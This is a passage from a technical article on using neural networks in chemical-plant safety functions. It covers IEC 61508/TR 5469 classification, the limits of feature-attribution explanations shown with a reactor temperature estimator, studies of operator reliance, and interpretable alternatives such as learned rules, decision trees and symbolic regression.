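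Level C therefore covers both a network that can start an accident by itself and one that can only mislead a person. A note also describes the level as including AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The example reactor only just meets its target, so a misleading estimate that doubled the number of missed alarms would breach that target. For a plant with so little margin, a Level C classification doesn't mean that mistakes in the advice are unimportant.

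### What would put the estimator in Class II?

According to TR 5469, deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. To show that a model belongs in Class II, developers consider three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, they choose desirable properties, find methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. These criteria form part of an overall safety argument.

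The main text reviews six groups of properties and risk factors: the degree of automation, transparency and explainability, the complexity of the environment, resistance to malicious inputs, hardware faults, and the maturity of the technology. Two worked examples, a car's camera system and a warehouse robot, use more specific properties. Most of them are easy to restate as questions about the reactor.

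| Property | Question for the hottest-point estimator |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Can someone state the correct estimate, and which reactor states the data must include? |
| Domain shift | Is the reactor still operating in states like those in the training data? |
| Generalisation | Is the estimate correct between and beyond the recorded states? |
| Robustness | Could a small error in one reading change the estimate greatly? |
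| Verifiability | How can testers tell that an estimate is right, and when have they tested enough? |
| Interpretability | Can engineers understand the result and how the network reached it? |
| Transparency | Do people know what the model consists of and why its developers designed it that way? |
| Confidence | Does the network indicate when its estimate is doubtful? |
| Diversity | Would a second model make different mistakes? |

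The answers can be detailed. In the car example, two people independently label each training image and a third labels a random 10% of them, to control the quality of the data. A comparable measure for the reactor would be to check the temporary rod of thermometers against a second instrument before and after each trial.

The scheme is vague on other points. The robot's verification criteria include test plans, statistical analysis and predetermined stopping rules, but TR 5469 doesn't specify how many errors would be too many. Both examples reach Class II because developers can name methods for each property, which is much easier than showing that the methods work well enough for SIL 2. The estimator could qualify in the same way, even if its developers had almost no data from a reactor with a failed stirrer. It would be stricter and more useful to interpret the scheme as withholding Class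 II until developers had shown that the methods also reduce the risk enough when the stirrer has failed.

### Ladkin's objection: controllers don't just make predictions

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system for many control applications. The text Ladkin quotes describes AI as a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and might produce a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle and the algorithm to an ordinary software library, so existing standards can deal with the algorithm.

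The counterexample is adaptive flight control. After a 1989 accident in which an airliner lost the use of all its control surfaces, NASA modified an MD-11 so that pilots could land it using engine thrust alone. Ladkin describes a neural network that translated the pilots' usual commands into different levels of thrust and continued to adapt during flight. This controller issues commands instead of predictions, and the knowledge it uses is stored in the network itself. It directly affects safety because a wrong command can crash the aircraft. It also operates in a feedback loop, since its commands change the aircraft's motion and it responds to the sensors' measurements of that motion. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

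Part of this objection depends on wording that differs from the published edition. The published edition describes AI as a model and its parameters, with the knowledge held in the parameters. That description fits the cooling network well, because its layers of units are generic and everything it has learned is in its 1,505 parameters. It also discusses how to keep a controller within safe limits, so the edition does not ignore control altogether.

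However, TR 5469 notes that its three-stage diagram leaves out the feedback loops that arise when an AI system changes the situation it responds to. Such feedback matters even for a neural network with fixed weights that controls a reactor's cooling. If its estimate is slightly low, it gives the reactor slightly too little water, the reactor warms, and the next readings may be less like the training data than the last. Testing the network on old records would miss this, because something else was controlling the reactor when they were made. A controller that keeps learning in use, as NASA's did, is excluded from every level except D, where it could have no effect on safety.

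Ladkin proposes judging models by three other qualities. A model is precise if the questions it answers have definite answers in the real world, accurate if its answers match them, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies each answer. The estimator is precise because the reactor always has a definite hottest temperature, whereas a question like "is this scan normal?" may not have a definite answer. The estimator isn't traceable, because a list of multiplications doesn't justify a temperature. The case for it would therefore rest on accuracy, which Ladkin would require on all inputs within the controller's operating range. This target is clearer than the one in TR 5469, but Ladkin doesn't say how to express it in terms of risk, which a SIL requires.

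### When will the standards change?

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, now in development, will succeed TR 5469. It will be a technical specification, which is more formal than a technical report but less formal than a full international standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of specialists in AI and functional safety is developing it. The series covers the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 3 will contain examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record.

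The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force, and Lundteigen's July 2026 text gives no date for the next one. TR 5469 reports that the entries on AI for fault correction and on dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions, in line with the work of the ISO/IEC group on AI. Rewording those two entries would remove a common source of confusion, but it would not change how the estimator fares on traceability, review or impact analysis, which come from other parts of the standard.

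## Can explanation methods show why a model decided?

Explanation methods can show which readings influenced a particular estimate, which helps engineers catch models that have learned the wrong thing, but they can't show what a model will do in a plant state that nobody has tried. Stitt and colleagues called the criticism that these models are black boxes outdated, relying partly on feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. These scores depend on choices that users rarely see, even though they look like measurements.

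### How Shapley values divide the credit

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For the hottest-point estimator, the players are the twelve readings, and the winnings are the difference between the current estimate and the average one. The score of reading i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

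where the sum runs over every set S of readings that doesn't include i. Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of readings in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The value v(S) is the model's estimate when only the readings in S are available, and the second bracket is the change in that value when reading i arrives as well. The fraction is the probability that exactly the readings in S come before i in a random order. So φᵢ is the average change that reading i makes when the readings arrive one at a time, in random order.

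*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the four conditions that only this formula meets. The scores must add up to the whole difference, interchangeable inputs must get equal scores, and an input that never changes v must get zero. The scores for a combination of two games must also be the same combination of the games' separate scores.

The formula needs v for every possible set of readings. Twelve readings give 4,096 sets, few enough for a computer to evaluate easily. With 52 inputs there would be about 4.5 quadrillion, so software usually evaluates only a sample.

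A harder problem is that a network with twelve inputs can't run on only three. Someone has to choose values for the other nine, and Shapley's conditions don't specify which values to use.

### One model, two explanations

In the earlier example, the two thermocouples always agreed and the model uses only x₁. Suppose both readings average 80 °C in the records and are now 90 °C. The interventional version of v fills in a missing reading with values from all the records, regardless of the other thermocouple's reading. The conditional version uses only records that match the available reading.

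| Readings available | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| x₁ only | 90 | 90 |
| x₂ only | 80 | 90 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

The versions differ only in the third row. When x₂ is 90 °C and x₁ is missing, the interventional version fills in the average of x₁, 80 °C. The conditional version uses only records where x₂ is 90 °C, and in all of them x₁ is also 90 °C.

With two inputs, both fractions in Shapley's formula are ½. The interventional scores are

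φ₁ = ½ (90 − 80) + ½ (90 − 80) = 10 and φ₂ = ½ (80 − 80) + ½ (90 − 90) = 0,

and the conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½ (90 − 80) + ½ (90 − 90) = 5 and φ₂ = ½ (90 − 80) + ½ (90 − 90) = 5.

An engineer worried about a failed sensor needs the interventional answer. It shows that sensor 2 has no effect on the estimate, so the model has no backup if sensor 1 fails. The conditional answer wrongly suggests that the model uses both sensors equally. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example and calls the conditional version misleading for strongly correlated inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. The equal split could help an engineer who wanted to know whether sensor 2 carries the same information as sensor 1.

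Repeating the calculation for other models that fit the same records shows a limit of both versions. The last column gives each model's estimate when the hottest point is 112 °C but sensor 1 has come loose and reads 20 °C.

| Model | Interventional scores (x₁, x₂) | Conditional scores (x₁, x₂) | Estimate with sensor 1 loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | 20 |
| 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ | 12, −2 | 5, 5 | 1.6 |
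| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 66 |
| the higher of x₁ and x₂ | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 112 |

The conditional scores are identical because that version uses only pairs of readings that agree, and all four models give the same estimate for those pairs. A test on held-back records misses the differences between the models for the same reason. The interventional version separates the first two models from the others, but it gives the average and the higher-reading rule equal scores, although one leaves the feed valve open when sensor 1 fails and the other closes it. An engineer could find this difference faster by running each model on readings of 20 °C and 112 °C.

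The interventional version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on pairs such as 80 and 90 °C, which never occur together in the records. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this an out-of-distribution problem. An engineer asking about broken sensors wants to try odd combinations, but with twelve readings, many combinations are physically impossible, such as zero feed flow with the heat output of a full feed. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, warn that naively varying every point in a plant's signals produces such infeasible samples, with unclear effects on the scores. Some of the credit may reflect how the network behaves in states that can't happen.

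### Gradients, relevance and counterfactuals

Integrated gradients also compares the current readings with a reference, called the baseline. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the current readings x and measures at each step how fast the output changes with each reading:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average rate of change of the output with reading i along the line).

The credit each input gets depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. In a plant, these could be the cooling water's flow and temperature rise, whose product is proportional to the heat removed. If the baseline is zero for both, each gets half the credit. If the baseline has normal flow but no temperature rise, the temperature rise gets all the credit. Both results are correct, but each explains how the output differs from a different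 baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network. It divides the output, say 90 °C, among the units of the last hidden layer, then among the units of the layer before, and so on until it reaches the twelve readings. The shares must add up to 90 at every stage. Many different divisions satisfy this conservation rule, so satisfying it doesn't show that a particular division is right.

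A counterfactual explanation gives the closest set of readings that would have changed the decision. If both thermocouples read 108 °C and the feed valve stays open, the smallest change that closes the valve for the model x₁ is to raise x₁ to 110 °C. For the average, both readings have to reach 110 °C, and for the higher-reading rule either one is enough. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the average from the higher-reading rule, which the Shapley scores did not. If a counterfactual is truly the nearest, no smaller change would have altered the decision. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that in practice a heuristic search produces the counterfactual, and such a search may miss the nearest one.

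### Tests on a simulated plant

Researchers often test these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. The plant has a water-cooled reactor, a condenser, a vapour-liquid separator, a compressor that returns vapour to the reactor, and a stripper that removes unreacted material from the product. The standard data set has 52 variables: 41 measurements and 11 valve positions or flows that the control system adjusts. It includes 20 faults, such as a lost feed, a change in cooling-water temperature or a sticking valve. Researchers introduce most of these faults deliberately, so they know the cause and can compare it with the explanation.

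*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) explains the decisions of a classifier that identifies faults from recent readings. The classifier is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier readings. The researchers calculated SHAP and integrated-gradients scores for the first 100 samples after each fault began, then averaged and normalised the scores.

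| Fault | Actual cause | Highest SHAP scores | Highest integrated-gradients scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Loss of feed A | Valve for feed A | Valve for feed A |
| 11 | Varying inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water | Reactor temperature, reactor cooling-water valve | Reactor cooling-water valve, reactor temperature |
| 8 | Varying composition of one feed | Compressor work, outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water | Outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water, reactor cooling-water valve |

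The methods agreed on most faults, and for faults in the reactor they identified the reactor's temperature and cooling. They differed on faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. For fault 8, Gravanis and colleagues prefer SHAP's explanation because the variables it identified deviated further from their normal values. This is a weak reason, because an explanation should describe what the classifier used, and a variable can deviate widely without influencing the classifier.

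Even where the explanations look right, they point to the affected part of the plant more than to the cause. The simulated plant has no thermometer on the cooling water's inlet and no analyser on the feed that varies in fault 8. Attribution can only score the model's inputs, so it could not have identified either cause.

Other studies show how easily researchers can mistake a symptom for a cause. *ABIGX* (2023) lists the root variables of fault 14, a sticking cooling-water valve, as the reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the water's outlet temperature. Both methods highlighted the same three variables for fault 11, in which the valve works properly and the water supply is at fault. The two faults need different repairs, and the list would give little help to an operator who suspected that the classifier had confused them. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated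 Convolution Neural Network* (2023) reports that SHAP found the "true root-cause" variable of fault 11, the reactor temperature, but that temperature changes because of the fault.

Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025) tried to trace symptoms to causes in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*. They used SHAP to choose the ten most influential variables, then ran five algorithms that infer a diagram of causes and effects from data. The condenser's cooling-water flow and the stripper's outflow were important in all five diagrams, which dos Santos and colleagues take as confirmation of SHAP's ranking. But the diagrams contained only variables that SHAP had selected, and both analyses used the same data, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

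A language model can turn such lists into prose. *FaultExplainer* (2024) does this for the Tennessee Eastman process, using a description of the plant and variables picked by a separate statistical method. With GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old, it produced plausible explanations but sometimes invented things. A current model would probably invent less, but it would still work from the symptoms that the statistical method picked.

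### How a controller hides a fault

Feedback control makes diagnosis harder because it keeps one variable normal by changing another. If the example reactor's cooling water arrives too warm, the controller opens the valve further and the vessel stays at its normal 80 °C. The valve position is now unusual, so an attribution method that flags unusual values will point to the valve even though it is working correctly.

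A faulty sensor can be even more misleading. Suppose all four thermometers in the vessel normally read 80 °C, and the one used for control starts to read 5 °C too low. The controller reduces the cooling until that thermometer reads 80 °C again, which leaves the vessel at 85 °C and the three working thermometers reading 85 °C. With normal operation as the baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the estimate's rate of change with respect to the faulty thermometer's reading by 80 − 80 = 0. The faulty thermometer therefore scores zero whatever the network does, and integrated gradients attributes an unusual estimate entirely to the valve and the working instruments.

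The Tennessee Eastman tests contain milder versions of this. When feed A is lost, the fault changes the measured flow, and the controller changes the valve setting. *Root-KGD* (2024) compared several diagnosis methods on this fault. One ranked the valve first and two ranked the flow first, and the paper accepts either as the root cause. An operator who inspected the valve might find nothing wrong with it.

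Gravanis and colleagues note that the control system's response to most faults affects the reactor. This may be why integrated gradients pointed to the reactor's cooling for fault 8, which starts in a feed. The researchers also expect the control system to absorb errors in parts of the plant further from the cause.

Methods can also miss the controller's actions. In fault 1, the proportions of two reactants in a feed change. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) found that older statistical methods missed a lasting shift in the setting for that feed's total flow, which "clearly plays a central role in the fault". The paper's method identifies variables that stay outside their normal range, which makes the controller's lasting countermeasures easier to see. To interpret any of these results, an engineer needs to know which variables the plant's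 controllers hold steady and which they adjust.

### Are the scores faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output, even when the model is wrong about the plant. Different methods often describe the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both methods ranked the inputs identically, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

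Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because methods that use different baselines or handle missing inputs differently measure different things. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. In a plant, the checklist would at least stop two contractors from giving an assessor conflicting charts without saying why they differ. It wouldn't protect against deliberate manipulation. The survey cites work in which attackers changed the explanation almost at will while barely changing the prediction.

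Testing whether a score is faithful requires a known right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) compares nine widely used methods with such an answer. The researchers built artificial images, tables and time series from which they could remove one component at a time without making the data unrealistic. They defined a component's true importance as the change in the model's output after its removal. They found significant limitations in current methods.

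Their standard is clear, but others could be chosen. If a missing reading is replaced by 80 °C, their standard gives both thermocouples in the higher-reading rule an importance of zero, because removing either one leaves the other reading 90 °C. The Shapley scores for the same rule were 5 and 5. Zero correctly shows that the plant can lose either sensor, but someone who took it to mean that neither sensor matters might remove both.

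Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions agree and finds that SHAP can still attribute those predictions to different inputs. It also cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated-gradients scores changed when researchers retrained the same network from different random starting weights. This needn't be a fault in the method. For the four thermocouple models, scores of 10 and 0 for one model and 5 and 5 for another correctly show a difference that can't be seen in the records. But an explanation approved for one version of the estimator can't be carried over to a retrained version, even if both have the same test error.

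### Do explanations help people spot a wrong answer?

If the estimator advises an operator, an explanation is useful for safety if it helps the operator reject wrong estimates without rejecting correct ones. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether explanations do this. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments with people doing their usual kind of work.

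In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked photographs of 200 electronic products for defects. All of them saw an AI quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong scores, and the others overruled 86.4%. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Those with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the wrong scores, compared with 57.7% for those without. Their overall accuracy was still higher because they accepted more of the correct scores.

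One likely reason for the difference is that some heatmaps are easier to check than others. A factory worker can look at the marked spot and see whether a part is missing, while a lesion can be hard to see even when it is pointed out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this. The more obvious an explanation made the AI's mistake, the less people relied on the wrong answer, although the last experiment added only 31 participants. An operator can't look at the hottest point of a closed reactor, so checking a list of scores for twelve readings is probably more like checking the X-ray than the circuit board.

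Suppose the estimate is too low in one overheating event out of five, as in the earlier example with the failed stirrer. Wrong estimates would then cause operators to miss about 0.6% of overheating events if they accepted them as rarely as the factory workers with heatmaps did, and almost 10% if they accepted them as often as the radiologists with heatmaps did. The higher figure is nearly the whole failure probability that engineers usually assume for an operator. Image inspection differs from control-room work, so these figures only show how much the rate of missed responses depends on how often operators accept wrong estimates.

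Three experiments give further reason for caution. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation added no accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but it warns against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

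Faithful explanations can also fail if people don't understand them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of signals, with highlighting meant to mark the parts that determined an AI's decision, and asked them to predict the decision. People did worse when only 70% of the highlighting was correct. Even when all of it was correct, only some people predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

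There is less evidence from plant operators. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 control-room operators from mining and paper-pulp production. They hid a model's forecast and asked operators to work it out from the explanations. Only four of the 13 operators whose strategies the paper reports used the explanations. The others forecast the process from the sensors they watch every day, some of which were missing from the display. *Human-centered Explainable-AI* also found that feature importance alone wasn't enough for operators in copper mining and paper-making. Counterfactuals may suit operators better because they describe a change instead of a score. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues developed counterfactual displays for pulp production after interviewing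 and observing ten operators.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a more relevant setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI that identified the root cause of a predicted failure and suggested a procedure, and the other had no AI. This design can test whether the AI support as a whole helps, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanation. A better experiment for the example reactor would give every operator the same estimate, give only some of them an explanation, and include events in which the estimate is dangerously low.

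Such an experiment would also need realistic time pressure. Kotriwala and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure how long people take to understand an explanation. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a review, warns that under pressure an explanation can fix an operator's attention on the model's account of the problem. People rely less on wrong advice if they have to form their own judgement first. A plant could build this step into routine decisions, but it would be harder to justify while a reactor is heating up.

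### What attribution can verify

Attribution is most useful before a model goes into service, when engineers have time to investigate an odd score. Suppose all the training examples with a pronounced hot spot come from one summer, when the cooling water was warm. The network may use the water's inlet temperature as a proxy for the date, and it would still pass a test on other records from the same period. An engineer who saw a high score for the inlet temperature would have reason to ask why and look for hot spots recorded in winter.

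Stitt and colleagues report this kind of error in chemical engineering, in a model that detected faults from incidental features of an image. They also describe a simple check in which developers add a column of random numbers to the inputs. Any real input that scores lower than the random one can safely be ignored, and a high score for the random numbers suggests that the model has fitted noise. They warn that explanations reveal little about a model that predicts badly, because they describe only how it responds to its inputs.

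Attribution can also help simplify a model. When dos Santos and colleagues retrained their neural network on the ten variables that SHAP had ranked highest, its accuracy stayed at 87.2%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare conditions the same weight as common ones, rose from 65.0% to 71.1%. A model with ten inputs also has fewer instruments whose bad readings can cause a wrong output. But selecting inputs by a ranking based on ordinary records may remove a redundant sensor that matters only when another one fails, so someone has to check the shortened list against the hazard study.

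During operation, attribution can direct an engineer to the part of the plant where a fault is showing, as it did for most of the Tennessee Eastman faults. This is useful for diagnosis as long as people treat the result as a starting point.

None of this sets a limit on the estimator's error in a new state. Günther and colleagues proved that if a model is sufficiently complex, someone who sees a prediction and its explanation may be able to conclude nothing about the model's predictions elsewhere. This holds for gradient explanations if the person knows only that the model is a smooth function, and for SHAP if the person knows only that it is a decision tree of unlimited depth. No finite number of explanations changes this. The explanations become informative only if the person also knows that the model is simple, for instance that its output changes slowly or that the tree is shallow.

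A thousand SHAP charts from the reactor's normal operation at 80 °C therefore can't rule out a dangerously low estimate at 108 °C when the stirrer has failed. They could help rule this out if the engineers had separate proof that the network's output never changes abruptly, but most of the assurance would then come from that proof.

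## Could plants use models that people can read?

If explanations are informative only when people already know that the model is simple, developers could use a simple model from the start. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched a model for every input could replace it. Any separate explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and its readers don't know which ones. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules, so its calculation serves as the explanation.

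Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as the reactor's twelve readings, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

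Rudin argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, as in the example of the two thermocouples, at least one of them is probably simple. But one of the simplest models in that example, x₁, leaves the feed valve open if sensor 1 fails low.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That would take little work for a model with twelve inputs, and an assessor could reasonably ask for it.

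### How much accuracy would a plant lose?

The usual reply is that readable models perform worse on harder problems. *Transparent AI* (2025) expects the gap to be larger when there are many inputs or complex non-linear relationships. In *XNNTab* (2025), the gap varied by dataset. On one, a large ensemble of decision trees scored 0.815 and a single tree 0.787, where 1 is perfect. On another, the ensemble scored 0.638, the single tree 0.448 and a linear model 0.224. But the paper's own method, a neural network redesigned to be interpretable, scored within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network on all seven datasets.

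Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared only readable methods, on 216 datasets. In one test, which resembles the reactor's problem, they trained the methods on three quarters of the range of the quantity to be estimated and tested them on the remaining quarter. Decision trees fell in the ranking, while symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, stayed near the top.

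An ordinary decision tree cannot estimate values outside the range of its training data, because each endpoint (leaf) outputs the average of the training examples that reached it. If the hottest example was 104 °C, the tree can never estimate more than 104 °C, and a shutdown triggered by an estimate of 110 °C will never act. An engineer can at least discover this limit by reading the leaves.

### Learned rules for ethylene oxidation

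*Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (Amblard, Groll and colleagues, 2026) tested learned rules on a process that can run away like the example reactor. Ethylene reacts with oxygen to form ethylene oxide. The reaction gives off heat, and both ethylene and ethylene oxide can burn. The researchers found no published plant readings from real accidents, so they modelled the process in a commercial simulator. They simulated each failure 125 times, varying its severity at random, and recorded 25 variables for up to 100 seconds.

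The main test covered six failures that have to be inferred from their effects:

- no ethylene in the supply
- a flow target set too low
- a temperature target set too low
- a leak before the compressor
- low cooling-water pressure
- a cooling-water outlet valve stuck closed

A program called DisPLAS searched for short if-then rules, each with a probability. By default, it used 75 runs per failure, held back a fifth of the examples for testing, and relied only on readings that a real plant would typically have, taken six seconds after the failure. It produced an average of 1.3 rules per failure, and each rule had about three conditions.

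With readings taken after 20 seconds, the rules included these:

- Ethylene is missing if the compressor's outlet pressure has fallen by at least 3 bar.
- There is a leak before the compressor if the measured flow is unchanged and the gas entering the heat exchanger has become warmer.
- The cooling-water valve is stuck closed if the measured gas temperature is between 165 and 166 °C.

An engineer should immediately object that the valve rule stops applying at 170 °C, because hotter gas doesn't suggest that the valve has come free. Another rule might cover 170 °C, so the reviewer has to read the whole set. In a related task, predicting how a failure affects equipment downstream, Amblard and colleagues describe some of the learned rules as "misleading".

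They compared the rules with five other methods, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model ranks a random example with the failure above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table leaves out two methods that did not beat the best score shown in any row.

| Test | Rules | Neural network | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
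| Six failures, usual instruments | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Ten failures, usual instruments | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Six failures, two instruments | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Six failures, all 25 variables | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, beat the rules when they had all 25 variables, so the paper's claim that rules can outperform other methods depends on which instruments a plant has. Limiting the random forest's trees to a depth of 4, instead of 15, made them easier to read but lowered the average AUC by around 0.1.

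These scores can't go into a LOPA, because an AUC of 0.92 is not a probability of failure on demand. The average also includes a lower score of 0.82 for the hardest failure. The test examples came from the same simulator as the training examples, no two failures happened at once, and the rules can't identify a type of failure that was missing from the training data. The researchers also gave each example of normal operation 2.25 times the weight of a failure example, to stop the rules from reacting to small deviations. For a shutdown, where a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, developers might want to give failure examples more weight instead.

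### Decision trees, and trees copied from a network

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the jacket outlet is above 60 °C, that leads to an action or estimate. A reviewer can follow every path and check whether any of them closes the cooling valve on a hot reactor.

Developers can also distil a neural controller into a tree by running the network in many plant states, recording its actions and training the tree to reproduce them. If the tree then replaces the network, reviewers who read it are reading the program that moves the valve. Otherwise, the tree is only an explanation of the network, with the weakness that Rudin describes.

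*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distilled a neural-network heat-pump controller into decision trees with 3 to 31 questions. With enough questions, trees grown unevenly, branch by branch, came closer to the network's performance than full trees of the same size. But the researchers trained the trees on two months of data and tested them on 14 days, too little to cover a year's weather.

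Copying a network into a decision tree can also make control rougher. A tree with fixed actions jumps between levels where a network would adjust smoothly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree that balances a pole keeps it swinging around upright instead of holding it still. A cooling valve that behaved like this would wear out faster.

Formulas in a decision tree's leaves can smooth out the jumps. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, imitated a conventional controller that repeatedly calculates the best feed flow for a simulated stirred reactor. The reactor stays at constant temperature, so thermal runaway can't occur. The tree has three questions about the reactant's concentration and four formulas. Its total deviation from the target was 1.9% greater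 than the original controller's. A tree with straight-line formulas did 89% worse than the original, and a single formula without a tree did 32% worse. Yet the straight-line tree had predicted the controller's actions three times as accurately as the single formula, so prediction error was a poor guide to how well a model would control the reactor.

One of Mitrai's leaves also shows that a person can read a formula without understanding it. For concentrations x of 0.69 or more, the feed flow in litres per minute is

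71.983 + 1.088eˣ − 0.407x²eˣ + 0.421xe^(1/x).

The correct answer there is always 75, and the formula stays within 0.01 of it up to x = 0.9, the highest concentration in the training data. Few reviewers would guess this without calculating some values.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression tries many combinations of operations and constants, looking for a short equation that fits the data. For the reactor it might find

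hottest point = T + 20F/P,

where T is the average vessel temperature, F the feed flow and P the stirrer's power. A reviewer can check the units and confirm that the estimate rises when the feed increases or the stirrer weakens. The reviewer can also see that a stopped stirrer means dividing by zero, so the software needs a separate response to P = 0.

Equations need to be checked together as well as individually, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Shared Symbolic Backbones for Physically Consistent Multi-Output Symbolic Regression*. Two fitted reaction rates may depend on temperature differently when they should depend on it in the same way, and separately fitted product yields may not add up to the total. Rodriguez's method lets several equations share parts. Sharing parts doesn't generally make the equations more accurate, but it helps when the data for each output are too weak to identify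 the shared part.

Rodriguez also runs the search without a suggested mechanism, with one the search may discard, and with one it must keep. If the search keeps the mechanism only when it must, the data don't support that mechanism. This is a useful check on engineers who are sure they know the chemistry, because fitting constants to an imposed equation shows only that the equation can fit.

A readable equation may not be the model that makes the forecasts. *Physics-informed and event-aware forecasting of ammonia emissions in aerobic chicken manure composting* (2026) provides equations for auditing how emissions respond to bursts of forced aeration, but a different statistical model forecasts emissions during those periods. A plant's reviewer should ask which of the two is installed.

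### Physical balances with a learned part

A hybrid model keeps the physics that engineers trust and learns the rest. *On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles* (Mukherjee, Giridhar and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes several arrangements: the learned part can correct the physical model's output, supply a quantity that the physical equations need, or exchange information with them in both directions. The paper's method automatically searches for the best arrangement and can find structures that people would not think of. These structures may be harder to review.

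In *Machine Learning-Assisted Surrogate Modeling with Multi-Objective Optimization and Decision-Making* (2025), a neural network supplies the reaction rate in a model of a steam-reforming reactor, while explicit equations balance mass and energy. This cut the simulation time from 65 seconds to about 4. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) similarly built a conventional feedback controller into a learned one. In simulations of a stirred reactor, the combination beat both a purely learned controller and a conventional one with fixed settings.

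For the example reactor, engineers could write a heat balance for the hottest zone:

C × (rate of change of T_hot) = Q − k(T_hot − T).

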